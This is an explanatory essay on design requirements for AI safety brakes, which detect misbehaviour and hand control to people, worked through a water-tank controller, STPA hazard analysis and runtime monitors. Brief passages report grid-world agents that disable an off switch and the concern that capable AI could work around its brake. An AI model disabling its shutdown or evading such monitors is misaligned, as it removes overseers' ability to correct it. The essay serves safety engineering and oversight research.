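# Design requirements for AI safety brakes: detecting unintended behaviour, disengaging safely, and human-computer interaction

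## What a safety brake is and where the requirement comes from

A safety brake is the part of an AI-controlled system that detects misbehaviour by the AI, keeps it from doing harm and lets people take control quickly. It is meant for AI controllers, which are AI systems whose outputs act on a physical or networked process without a person approving each one. The process could be a water network whose pumps the AI sets, a power grid it balances or city traffic whose lights it times.

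The term "safety brake" comes from Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a white paper on AI regulation published in May 2023. One of its five recommendations was that governments should require "effective safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Microsoft repeated the passage almost word for word in *Governing AI* for India, and *Governing AI* for Japan has a section with the same title. The original passage is about three pages long, and two of its sentences cover what a brake has to do. Microsoft left the design to engineers and regulators.

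### The argument from the lift

Microsoft argued from the history of lifts. It said the public distrusted a metal box hanging from a cable until 1854, when Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own hoist above a crowd at the New York World's Fair and a brake caught the car. Circuit breakers in houses, emergency brakes on school buses and collision-avoidance equipment in aircraft later followed the same pattern, in which people kept using a dangerous technology but added a device for when it failed.

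The story of Otis's demonstration has been exaggerated over time. In Elevator World's *Elisha Otis’ “Improved Elevator”*, the historian Lee Gray checked it against newspapers and trade journals from 1854. He confirmed that Otis rode the platform and cut the rope, but found the importance of the event hard to establish. He also cited a remark in a German journal from that December that lift shafts had long had similar devices. Gray quoted a description of the mechanism. Ratchet teeth ran up the wooden uprights on either side of the platform, and the tension of the rope held a set of pads clear of the teeth. If the rope broke, a stiff spring pushed the pads into the teeth and the platform stayed where it was.

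The lift brake is a decent argument for giving an AI controller a brake, but it gives little help in designing one. The failure it guarded against was a single event that could be detected from the rope's tension alone, and a stopped lift is safe for at least some hours. An AI controller generally has neither advantage. It can issue well-formed commands that are wrong for the situation even when no hardware has failed, and many processes do harm when they stop.

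### Which systems, and what Microsoft asked of governments

Microsoft did not want brakes on everything. An office assistant or a customer-service bot inside a power company would need none. As a starting point for discussion, the company proposed to cover AI systems that have all of these features:

- their decisions or actions affect large networked systems;
- they take in or direct physical inputs and outputs;
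- they operate autonomously or semi-autonomously;
- they could cause harm on a large scale, whether physical, economic or environmental.

A strict reading of the list excludes trading algorithms because they move nothing physical, even though economic harm counts. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his September 2023 written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Smith (2023) conceded that "relatively few" AI systems then had the kind of control over critical systems that would require a brake. He wanted rules in place before such systems became common.

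The white paper then set out four steps for governments:

1. Define the class of high-risk systems that need brakes.
2. Require developers to build brakes into those systems by design, at more than one level.
3. Make sure that operators test and monitor the systems, component by component and in the setting where they will work.
4. Allow such systems to run only on licensed AI infrastructure, meaning data centres whose operators have built in another point at which people can intervene.

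The licence is meant as a second layer of protection in case the brake inside the application fails. Microsoft sells data-centre capacity, so it has a commercial interest in who gets a licence. It said that an infrastructure operator need not be a large cloud provider and that a utility could qualify with its own machines. When GeekWire suggested to Smith after the hearing that few companies could afford licensing regimes, he said a regime open to only a small number of companies would be "a huge step backwards".

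Microsoft was less consistent about who must build the brake. The detailed steps assign the job to developers, but the summary earlier in the same paper assigns it to operators. Smith's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, a June 2023 version for European readers, also assigns it to operators. Under the clearer division in the Senate testimony, developers build the brakes and deployers must prove that they can operate them. This split is sensible because a water company cannot rewrite the AI it has bought, and the AI's developer will not be in the control room to operate the brake.

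The phrase is also used more loosely. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, the Senate proposal by Blumenthal and Hawley that Smith was testifying about, lists among its "safety brakes" a duty to tell people when AI is making decisions about them and a right to human review. These are consumer protections and have little to do with stopping a machine.

### The core design principle

The two sentences on what a brake must do contain three requirements. The system should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", must be able to "disengage or deactivate in the event that it demonstrates unintended behavior", and should embody "best practice in human-computer interaction design". The Senate testimony keeps the first two but omits the third, although the duty on deployers to show that they can work the brake partly overlaps with it.

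The first requirement refers to "consequences" and the second to "behavior", which are different things. Unintended behaviour is an action of the controller that its designers or operators did not want, whether or not it does harm. An unintended consequence is an unwanted effect on the process or the world, and it can occur even when no single action looks wrong. For example, an AI that switches a pump on and off forty times an hour shows unintended behaviour even if the water level stays perfect. An AI that follows its instructions to fill a tank overnight on cheap electricity may leave the water standing so long that it goes stale, which is an unintended consequence. A brake that checks only for odd actions would miss the stale water, while one that checks only water levels would not detect the rapid switching until the pump wore out.

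Disengaging an AI takes control away from it but may leave it running, whereas deactivating it stops it from running. Microsoft offered the two as alternatives and gave no rule for choosing between them.

Microsoft left three larger questions open. It did not define unintended behaviour, and a system that learns its own way of doing a job may have no written description to check its behaviour against. It also did not say what state the process should be in after the AI disengages. The paper describes slowing something down or stopping it, which suits a train but may not suit other processes. Finally, the paper says that the right people should use the brake "quickly" and that it should be provable that humans remain in control at all times, but it gives no figure for either requirement. Microsoft did raise the concern that a more capable AI might work around its brake, but based on tests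 in 2023 it did not think the systems of the day could. Smith said in his testimony that the details deserved further consideration.

Microsoft said the design requirements should come from system safety, a discipline that engineers in aviation, car-making and nuclear power use to trace how a whole system can cause harm. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technical choices about the model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, so the hazard analysis must also cover the setting, the people affected and the institutions around the system. On that view, engineers can certify a brake only for a particular process.

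### A water tank, and the parts of a brake

In this example, which uses round figures, a fictional town draws 500 cubic metres (m³) of water an hour from a tank. An AI controller sets the inflow from the pumps between 0 and 1,100 m³ an hour. The tank starts with 900 m³ of water and overflows at 1,200 m³. Below 300 m³, the mains lose pressure and may then draw in polluted water from the ground around them.

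Like any automatic controller, this one works in a loop. A sensor measures the volume in the tank. The controller takes in the measurement and works out a command, the pumps carry the command out, the volume changes, and the sensor measures again. The volume grows or shrinks at the rate of inflow minus demand, so the time to harm is the room left in the tank divided by that difference:

| Fault, starting from 900 m³ | Net change | Room before harm | Time to harm |
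|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps stuck at 1,100 m³/h | +600 m³/h | 300 m³ below overflow | 30 minutes |
| Pumps off | −500 m³/h | 600 m³ above the low limit | 72 minutes |
| Inflow slightly high, at 560 m³/h | +60 m³/h | 300 m³ below overflow | 5 hours |

A single town's water tank might not meet Microsoft's test of large-scale harm, but the water system is one of Microsoft's examples, and the arithmetic is easy to follow.

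A safety brake is added to this loop and has five parts. A monitor checks whether the controller or the process is behaving as intended; here it might compare the tank's volume with limits, or the AI's commands with the town's demand. A decision rule sets when the brake should act on the monitor's finding, such as when the volume passes 1,100 m³. The moment the brake acts is called a trip, and a trip when nothing is wrong is a false trip. A means of intervention changes what reaches the pumps. It can be a switch that cuts the AI off from them, or a safety filter, which checks each command before it takes effect and alters or blocks unsafe ones. With a filter, the AI may stay in charge.

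The fourth part is a safe state, a condition in which the process can be held for as long as necessary without causing harm. For Otis's hoist, this was a platform at rest. For the tank, turning the pumps off is safe for only 72 minutes and running them at full is safe for only 30. After that, either would cause a different emergency from the one that triggered the brake. An inflow equal to demand would be safe indefinitely, but something has to keep adjusting it. This is done by a fallback controller, which is simpler than the AI, trusted, and runs the process after the brake has disengaged the AI. For the tank, a float switch that turns the pumps on when the level is low and off when it is high would almost be enough.

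The remaining part is human control, which consists of the alarms, the displays, the stop control, and people with the training and authority to use them. A takeover is the transfer of control from the AI to a person. Otis's brake worked without anyone operating it, which is part of why it was so good, whereas the aircraft equipment in Microsoft's list leaves the decision to the pilot. An AI brake will usually have to work both ways, because some failures leave no time for a person to act and others require judgement that fixed rules can't provide.

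Most of this will be familiar to plant engineers. Chemical works have long used safety instrumented systems, which Honeywell (2017) describes as combinations of sensors, logic solvers and final elements such as valves, in a different layer of protection from the ordinary control system. Microsoft's sentence, taken literally, lacks this separation because the AI system detects its own misbehaviour and disengages itself. A fault in the AI could then disable the brake too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables two supposedly separate protections at once. Smith worded the point better in testimony, calling for an ability to disengage or deactivate "the AI system", which a separate device can do.

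Shutting down the AI's computers at the licensed data centre deactivates the AI but does not change the pump setting. If the pumps keep following their last command when commands stop arriving, and that command was 1,100, the tank still overflows. The data-centre layer protects the town only if equipment at the waterworks responds safely when the AI's commands stop.

### The time budget

Microsoft's "quickly" does have a counterpart in process engineering. Process safety time, in the definition that EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes from the international standard IEC 61508, runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The last column of the table gives three examples. A brake is quick enough if

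> detection + decision + action + settling < process safety time

Detection lasts from the start of the failure until the monitor has evidence of it. Decision then lasts until the brake trips, action until the pumps or valves have carried out the brake's command, and settling until the process has reached its safe state. The OPC Foundation, an industrial-software standards body, defines the response time of a safety function as running until the actuators (here the pumps) have reached their own safe state, in the worst case and with errors or failures present. Any time the process then needs to settle is additional. Designers are tempted to stop timing when the stop command is sent, which leaves out both action and settling.

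Detecting a fault tends to use up most of the time available to respond to it. Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who sits on the committee for IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, illustrated this in a January 2025 podcast with a reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while. Heat builds up, the temperature drifts out of its normal range and then climbs to the trip point, and the metal sleeve around the thermometer also has to warm through. Minutes may pass before the safety system has anything to react to, and Marszal said engineers have to "throw that away". His committee planned to base the requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time, which counts only the time left after the trip point. The set of standards that the IEC (2026) issued in February still contained the 2016 and 2017 edition of IEC 61511.

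A safety instrumented function (SIF) is one job of a safety instrumented system. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) measures the time available to it from the trip point. He requires the response times of the sensor, logic and final element to total less than this time, minus an allowance for error in the trip setting. He uses the response times expected at the end of the equipment's service life, because valves stick and sensors foul. Dearden finds the common rule of thumb, that a safety function should use no more than half the available time, somewhat arbitrary, since it amounts to assuming that equipment slows by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. Marszal also sees no need for the one-half limit. He usually specifies ten seconds, with one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve.

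Ten seconds makes little difference to the tank. Suppose the pumps stick at full and the brake trips when the volume reaches 1,100 m³, 20 minutes into the fault and 10 minutes before the tank overflows. An automatic brake spends two seconds on sensing and logic, then perhaps three minutes slowing the pumps from 1,100 to 500 m³ per hour to avoid bursting a pipe. Another 15 m³ flows in during that time, so the tank settles at about 1,115 m³. If the trip only sounds an alarm, and a person needs 12 minutes to reach the screen, understand it and act, the tank overflows two minutes before they act. Those 12 minutes are enough if a monitor that compares the AI's command with the town's demand raises the alarm two minutes into the fault. The volume is then 1,040 m³ when the person acts and about 1,055 m³ once the pumps have slowed.

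The 30 minutes also depends on how much water the town is drawing. If it draws only 200 m³ an hour at night, the same fault overflows the tank in 20 minutes, so the time budget has to be short enough for that case. An inflow that is only slightly high, at 560 m³ an hour against 500, leaves five hours, but a monitor could easily attribute the difference to a leaking main or a hot afternoon.

A designer can also lengthen the time available by restricting what the AI can do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that for high-risk or irreversible actions AI should have only limited, observable and reversible authority, with a human fallback. If the pump controls refused any setting outside 300 to 700 m³ an hour, then in the worst case the tank would take 90 minutes to overflow instead of 30, and three hours to drain instead of 72 minutes. But the AI could no longer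 refill the tank quickly, for example while firefighters were emptying it.

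## What counts as unintended behaviour

A monitor compares what it observes with a reference and reports any difference. Microsoft wanted AI systems to disengage when they show "unintended behavior", but a monitor can't detect this until someone has written down the intended behaviour. For the water tank, the reference could be the AI's training objective, a record of normal operation, the output of a simpler controller running alongside the AI, or a list of limits.

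The training objective is the weakest of these. If the developers rewarded cheap electricity and forgot about reserves for firefighting, the AI can score perfectly while it runs the tank almost dry, and a monitor using the same score will find nothing wrong. Comparing the AI's behaviour with a record of ordinary days can expose faults nobody foresaw, but it will also flag the right response to a rare event, such as pumping at full rate through a warehouse fire. A simpler controller provides a definite action to compare against at every moment, but the town presumably bought the AI to outperform a float switch, so the two will often disagree when nothing is wrong.

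Limits don't detect unintended behaviour that stays within them, but people can debate them before the system runs, and whether the AI has breached one is a factual question. Anyone who instead compares the AI's behaviour with a record of earlier behaviour or with a simpler controller still has to decide how large a difference matters, which amounts to setting a limit.

### Causes, behaviour and consequences

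At least five things can go wrong with the tank. Unless a row gives another figure, the town draws 500 m³ an hour and the tank starts at 900 m³.

| Source | What the AI does | What happens to the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault: the level sensor sticks at 600 m³ | Pumps at 1,100 m³/h to refill a tank that needs no refilling | Overflows in 30 minutes |
| Wrong objective: the developers rewarded only cheap electricity | Keeps the pumps off until the night tariff, when 320 m³ remains | No harm yet, but under three minutes from losing pressure |
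| Situation outside the training data: a festival doubles demand to 1,000 m³/h | Treats the falling level as a sensor error and holds inflow at 500 m³/h | Loses pressure in 72 minutes |
| Misuse: a contractor with a valid login runs the tank down for an unapproved job | Turns the pumps off, as instructed | Loses pressure in 72 minutes |
| Harmless actions in combination: a crew flushes 250 m³ through the mains on an afternoon when the AI has let the tank fall to 500 m³ | Holds inflow at 500 m³/h, as on other days | Falls to 250 m³ and loses pressure |

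A system with the wrong objective behaves in unintended ways before there is any unintended consequence. In the flushing case, the consequence is unintended even though no action would look wrong by itself, since the crew could safely take 250 m³ from a tank holding 900. A definition of "unintended" must also specify whose intentions count, because in the misuse case the contractor intended what happened and the water company did not.

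Accidents in which no part breaks are common enough that *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, opens with a collection of them. The Mars Polar Lander's software used sensors on the legs to determine when to shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, so the software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a fault of this kind, in which the computer follows a correct procedure but disables the thrusters in flight because its internal model wrongly has the spacecraft on the ground.

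Another of their cases involves a device similar to a safety brake. A car-rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the boat's motion set the devices off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device met its specification, but its designers had apparently not considered that the cars might be carried by boat.

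### From losses to written constraints

The handbook's method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of work by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts using STPA start with the outcomes people want to avoid and work back to the commands that could cause them, whereas with older methods they mostly start with a part and consider how it could fail.

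An analyst first lists the losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected consider unacceptable. For the tank, these might be illness from polluted water, flood damage, and a town without water for taps or fire hoses. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Designers must be able to control a hazard, so a drought would not qualify. The tank's hazards could be a volume above 1,200 m³, a volume below 300 m³, and a waterworks that cannot pump as much as the town draws. The *STPA Handbook* recommends listing no more than seven to ten hazards and advises against describing them with words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", because such words leave the dangerous condition undefined, as Microsoft's wording does.

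Negating a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as that the volume must stay below 1,200 m³. To work out what the constraint requires of the AI, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and components in the system. For the tank, the operators instruct the AI, the AI commands the pumps, and the sensor reports the volume. The diagram also records each controller's process model, its internal representation of what it controls.

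Then the analyst takes every command in the diagram and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example on the tank |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AI does not raise the inflow when the tank is nearly empty |
| Given when unsafe | The AI commands full inflow when the tank is nearly full |
| Wrong time or order | The AI restarts a pump so soon after stopping it that the motor overheats |
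| Wrong duration | The pumps hold a refilling command after the tank has refilled |

Each entry has to state its context, because an action such as "the AI commands full inflow" is unsafe only in some contexts. If it were always unsafe, nobody would have made that command available to the AI.

The last step is to identify why each unsafe action might happen, for instance because of a stuck sensor, a wrong process model or a late instruction. It also covers safe commands that the equipment fails to carry out.

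The four entries yield four constraints. Assume a meter measures the town's demand and the pumps change their flow by 200 m³/h each minute, the rate in the earlier example.

1. At or below 400 m³, the AI must command at least as much inflow as the town draws.
2. At or above 1,100 m³, the AI must not command more inflow than the town draws.
3. The AI must wait 15 minutes before restarting the pumps, and must not stop them when the tank holds less than 700 m³.
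4. Any command lapses after two minutes unless the AI renews it, and the pumps then return to matching demand.

The numbers come from the worst case. The pumps take five and a half minutes to go from 1,100 m³/h to zero, or back, and in that time the volume can move by up to 50 m³ in the wrong direction. Two minutes on an outdated command can add another 37 m³. The total of 87 m³ fits within the 100 m³ margin at either end of the tank. The 700 m³ in the third constraint prevents a conflict with the first. A town drawing 1,100 m³/h, the most the pumps can supply, uses 275 m³ in 15 minutes, which leaves 425 m³.

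Written this way, the constraints are specific enough for a monitor to check or a filter to enforce. They also deal with most of the problems in the table. The first constraint stops the water level from continuing to fall during the festival, the contractor's job and the flushing of the mains, although none of them appears in it. During the flushing, the tank would level off at about 390 m³.

Written constraints would not catch the stuck sensor, though, because the AI and any monitor reading the same sensor would both rely on the 600 m³ figure. Dobbe, following Leveson, lists four conditions for control: a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A written constraint supplies only the goal. Elsewhere in his chapter, Dobbe discusses a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016.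 US investigators found that the car's automation could not identify a truck crossing its path. A rule telling the car to avoid trucks would therefore not have prevented the crash.

### Hazard analyses of AI agents

In 2025 and 2026 several groups tried STPA on AI systems that humans might lose control over. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) worked through a published scenario in which a company uses an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research, and extended the analysis to the people and teams around the agent. One unsafe control action is a late shutdown. One possible organisational cause is that the security staff notice the problem but lack the authority to overrule managers who want urgent work finished.

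Mylius applied the method only on paper and recommended a trial on a real system. His main evidence that the method is useful comes from a pilot on ordinary software at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. By the pilot's own estimate, the company could have prevented at least four major incidents if the analysis had been done before they happened.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents. They identified six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene, which is the same problem the brake's time budget addresses. They wrote three tiers of constraints: avoid the hazard, get out of it if it occurs, and repair the damage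 if a loss follows. The handbook already had the first two tiers. On the tank, the third tier would require the company to clean up after a flood and correct its cause before the AI resumed control.

They also applied the four kinds of unsafe action to the stop command. An oversight team can fail to stop a harmful agent, stop one that is working properly, or stop a harmful one after the damage is done. A needless stop may also make staff trust the next alarm less.

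The same researchers used a different method, which looks for trouble arising from normal variation in work, to describe how controls could gradually weaken without any failure. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, somebody removes alert rules that never caught anything, and human reviewers face more output. Each change is reasonable at the time. The tank's constraints could weaken in the same way if operators kept raising the 1,100 m³ limit to avoid nuisance trips.

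Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that little of this has been confirmed. They call their findings candidates, say that other analysts would plausibly have produced a different list of hazards, and decline to rank the hazards because they had no operating data. A language model drafted about 250 explanations for the unsafe actions, and a second instance grouped them into roughly 30 types.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) got furthest towards constraints a machine can enforce in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. In their example, a user books a medical appointment over a work meeting, and a calendar agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. The researchers derived the requirement that such emails leave out private reasons, then sharpened it into a rule that no email may contain data labelled private to anyone but its recipient. They built a formal model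 of the agent and its tools, and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program soon found leaks without the rule but none with it, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rule.

That result holds for the model, within the length searched, and only if the labels are right. Enforcement in a running system was still future work. The literature offers even less for tanks and power grids. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of AI-related causes for analysts to use as prompts, but it excludes systems in which an AI is the automated controller.

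### Measuring side effects in general

STPA needs a new analysis for every system. Machine-learning researchers have instead looked for a general definition of an unwanted side effect that a designer could add to any objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out the problem in its current form, using the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that route is faster. The designer could penalise breaking vases, but could not write a separate penalty for everything else the robot might break. The paper suggested penalising changes to the environment in general, but noted that a crude version would make the robot resist changes made by anyone else. A better version would compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

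*Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) proposes a penalty based on how much harder each possible state of the environment has become to reach than if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, while moving a chair incurs a small one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximises

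> R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing. R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The designer picks *n* other goals, which can be random, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still pursue goal *i* after taking the action. The bars give the absolute difference, so gains and losses in ability of the same size add the same penalty. Dividing the sum by *n* averages over the goals, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward.

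Both groups tested their penalties in small grid worlds. In one of Krakovna's tests, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state took the sushi off the belt so the customer couldn't eat it. This incentive disappeared when the penalty instead compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on. One of Turner's tests had an off switch. An ordinary agent disabled it to finish its task, while an agent with the full penalty left it alone. An agent penalised only for losses of ability also disabled the switch, because staying on counted as a gain.

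A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), used larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules. Agents with a single random goal in the penalty still completed their tasks and avoided many side effects. The tests in all these papers were simulations. The recent hazard analyses of AI agents went back to writing requirements for each system.

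The tank shows one difficulty with using such a penalty on infrastructure. A robot can avoid breaking a vase by standing still, but a water supply can fail if the AI does nothing. Suppose the pumps are off, the tank is down to 400 m³ and the AI sends one command every 15 minutes. If it does nothing, the mains lose pressure after 12 minutes. Suppose also that one other goal is 90% attainable if the AI starts the pumps and 20% attainable if it doesn't. With *n* and λ both equal to one, the formula gives a penalty of 0.7 for starting the pumps and zero for letting the mains fail. The ordinary reward can outweigh that penalty, but only if the designer has already given enough weight to keeping the water on, and the penalty was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

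The penalty is also part of the AI's training, so it cannot serve as an independent brake. Dobbe objects to a narrow focus on the model and cites Amodei's paper as an example.

### Whether the list can be complete

If no general measure will do, a brake depends on a list. The case for thinking that engineers can complete one in advance runs roughly as follows:

1. The people affected can say which losses they will not accept.
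2. Every loss comes about through one of a small number of hazards.
3. A command can contribute to a hazard in only four ways.
4. For each command, analysts can find all the contexts in which it is unsafe.

The claim about losses is plausible for a tank, but less so the broader a system's purpose is. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose agents.

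The claim about hazards is easy to get wrong, even for a system as simple as a water tank. The list of three hazards above doesn't include stale water, which an AI can cause while obeying all four constraints. STPA allows analysts to add a hazard later, but only if someone thinks of it.

The *STPA Handbook* describes the four categories of unsafe action as "provably complete". This is fair, since a command is either given or not, and if given it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But each category can contain many unsafe actions, and an analyst still has to find them all.

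The argument fails because it depends on finding all the contexts. The designers of the anti-theft device knew what it did but did not consider the ferry. The problem is worse when an AI has a wide choice of actions. The tank's AI sends one number, whereas the coding agent studied by Carlucci and colleagues can run almost any instruction on a computer. Their analysis covers all of those instructions in a single row, where the unsafe action is running commands that "exceed scope of assigned task", which is close to a circular definition of unintended behaviour. Barrett and colleagues say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee to find every hazard. Automating the analysis also adds new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and found, among other things, that the tool could email out a report with unresolved errors.

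A defender of safety brakes can reply that a brake needs only limits on outcomes, not knowledge of the contexts. If the inflow rises whenever the tank reaches 400 m³, nobody has to foresee the festival or the flushing crew. This is a good reply, and for the tank it removes most of the difficulty raised by the fourth premise. It also works when an AI fails in an entirely new way, provided the failure shows up in the volume and the pumps still respond to commands.

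Limiting outcomes works less well when the harm occurs at the same time as its first observable sign. A monitor could observe that coworkers know about a medical appointment only after the email has been sent, so Doshi and colleagues had to restrict the action instead. The reply also doesn't refute the first two premises, because limits on outcomes protect only against outcomes that someone has listed and can observe. A limit on stale water would need some estimate of the water's age, but the tank's only sensor measures volume.

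## Detecting unintended behaviour while the system runs

A constraint only protects people once a monitor checks it, and the monitor can only use what it can measure. At the waterworks, it can measure the volume of water in the tank, the town's demand and the commands the AI sends. Suppose the company also fits a meter on the pumps to measure how much water they deliver.

Engineers have four main ways of turning such measurements into an alarm. A monitor can check whether a measurement has passed a limit, compare the process with a prediction, check whether the AI is in an unfamiliar situation, or look for patterns that preceded earlier failures. The first two methods are old and work well on a tank. Much of the recent research is on robots that act on camera images. Nobody can set a sensible limit for a single pixel, so researchers train monitors for these robots from data.

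### Limits on the process

A limit monitor compares one measurement with a fixed number and raises an alarm if the measurement is on the wrong side. It needs no training, anyone can check the rule, and it works whatever caused the measurement to cross the limit.

Its weakness is delay, because the monitor can't detect a problem until the process has moved towards harm. If the pumps stick at 1,100 m³ an hour with 900 m³ in the tank, the volume rises by 10 m³ a minute, and an alarm set at 1,050 m³ sounds after 15 minutes. A person who needs 12 minutes to respond acts at minute 27, when the tank holds 1,170 m³. The pumps then take three minutes to slow down, and the volume peaks at about 1,185 m³, just short of overflowing.

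A lower limit would give more time but cause more false alarms, because the constraints allow the AI to refill the tank to 1,100 m³. The alarm at 1,050 m³ would already sound during some ordinary refills, and one at 950 m³ would sound during most of them. A limit also would not detect the stuck level sensor, because the alarm relies on the same reading as the AI.

### Comparing the process with a prediction

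A monitor with a model of the process can predict what should happen next and subtract the prediction from what it measures. The difference is called the residual. The simplest version for the tank compares the flow the AI commands with the flow the pumps deliver. If the AI commands 500 m³ an hour and the pumps are stuck at 1,100, the residual is 600 m³ an hour at the first check. A monitor that checks once a minute and requires three bad readings in a row raises the alarm after three minutes. The same person now acts at minute 15, and the tank peaks at about 1,065 m³.

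Small faults are harder to detect. Suppose the pumps deliver 560 m³ an hour on a command of 500, and their meter is too coarse to show the difference. The monitor can still predict the tank's volume from the command and the town's demand. The volume should stay constant, but it rises by 1 m³ a minute. If the level readings have an error equivalent to about 1 m³, no single residual stands out from the noise.

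The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds the residuals up so that a small persistent error eventually shows:

> Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here rₜ is the residual at check *t*, the measured change in volume minus the predicted change. The monitor subtracts an allowance, *k*, at every check so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. It keeps the sum from falling below zero because a long quiet spell could otherwise make the sum so negative that it would hide a later fault. The threshold *h* sets how large the sum must be to trigger the alarm.

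With *k* at 0.5 m³ and *h* at 10 m³, a residual averaging 1 m³ adds about half a cubic metre per check, so the alarm sounds after roughly 20 minutes. The level alarm at 1,050 m³ would take two and a half hours. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m³, and each error is independent of the last, a standard approximation gives one false alarm about every 100 days. Raising *h* to 15 m³ lengthens the delay to 30 minutes and cuts false alarms to about one every 40 years. That is worth the extra ten minutes when the fault takes five hours to do harm, although real noise seldom fits the assumptions behind these false-alarm rates.

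A second sum, which adds up residuals in the other direction, can catch the stuck level sensor. The AI pumps at 1,100 m³ an hour to refill a tank that seems to hold 600 m³. The volume should rise by 10 m³ a minute, but the reading doesn't change, so the alarm sounds at the second check.

A small residual shows only that the process is following its commands. If the AI commands 1,100 m³ an hour for no good reason, the pumps deliver it, the tank fills as predicted and the residual stays near zero. The monitor could compare the command with the town's demand, but then it would raise an alarm at every refill. A large residual doesn't identify the fault, because pumps that deliver 60 m³ an hour too much produce the same residual as a demand meter that reads 60 m³ an hour too high.

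Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, say these classical methods need little computation and are easy to interpret. But they consider them a poor fit for robots because the methods assume steady conditions, independent noise and an accurate model of how the machine moves.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain models

When the correct command is unknown, a monitor can still estimate whether the AI is in the kind of situation it was trained for. The monitor receives the same inputs as the controller, such as camera images and joint positions, and scores how much they differ from the training data. Some monitors also measure uncertainty, for example by sampling several possible next actions from the controller and checking how much they differ.

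In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a monitor for robots that learn by imitating people. They trained it only on successes, reasoning that a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of each. In the best-performing version, a neural network learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a standard distribution. Observations unlike the successes land far from the centre of that distribution, and the monitor raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold that varies over the course of the task.

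Several versions of the monitor were tested on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The best version in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. A designer would probably get slightly lower accuracy, because they have to pick one version in advance. On average, the alarms came before a successful run would have finished, which was early enough to be useful.

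The main problem is that a detector can mistake an unfamiliar situation for a failure. When the robot worked with a green towel instead of the white and grey ones it had trained with, or started with a crumpled towel, some versions of the detector marked nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new setting helped, but an operator facing a situation for the first time has no such runs.

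In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) address this with a monitor that raises an alarm only if the observations stay unfamiliar over a short window and the robot's possible next moves also stay uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the moves are scattered. They avoid variance because it is also high when a robot has two good options far apart, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. They report higher accuracy and earlier detection than previous methods across five environments. But the monitor misses a controller that is confidently wrong. In the festival example, if every command drawn from the AI is 500 m³ an hour, the monitor raises no alarm because the commands don't vary, even though the situation is unfamiliar.

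The uncertainty can also come from a separate model. Ward and colleagues trained a world model only on successful runs. This network predicts what a robot's cameras and joints will register next. In a simulated pushing task, its uncertainty rose when they changed the colour of the object or removed the friction. On recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre, their monitor detected 3.8% more failures than the next-best learned method.

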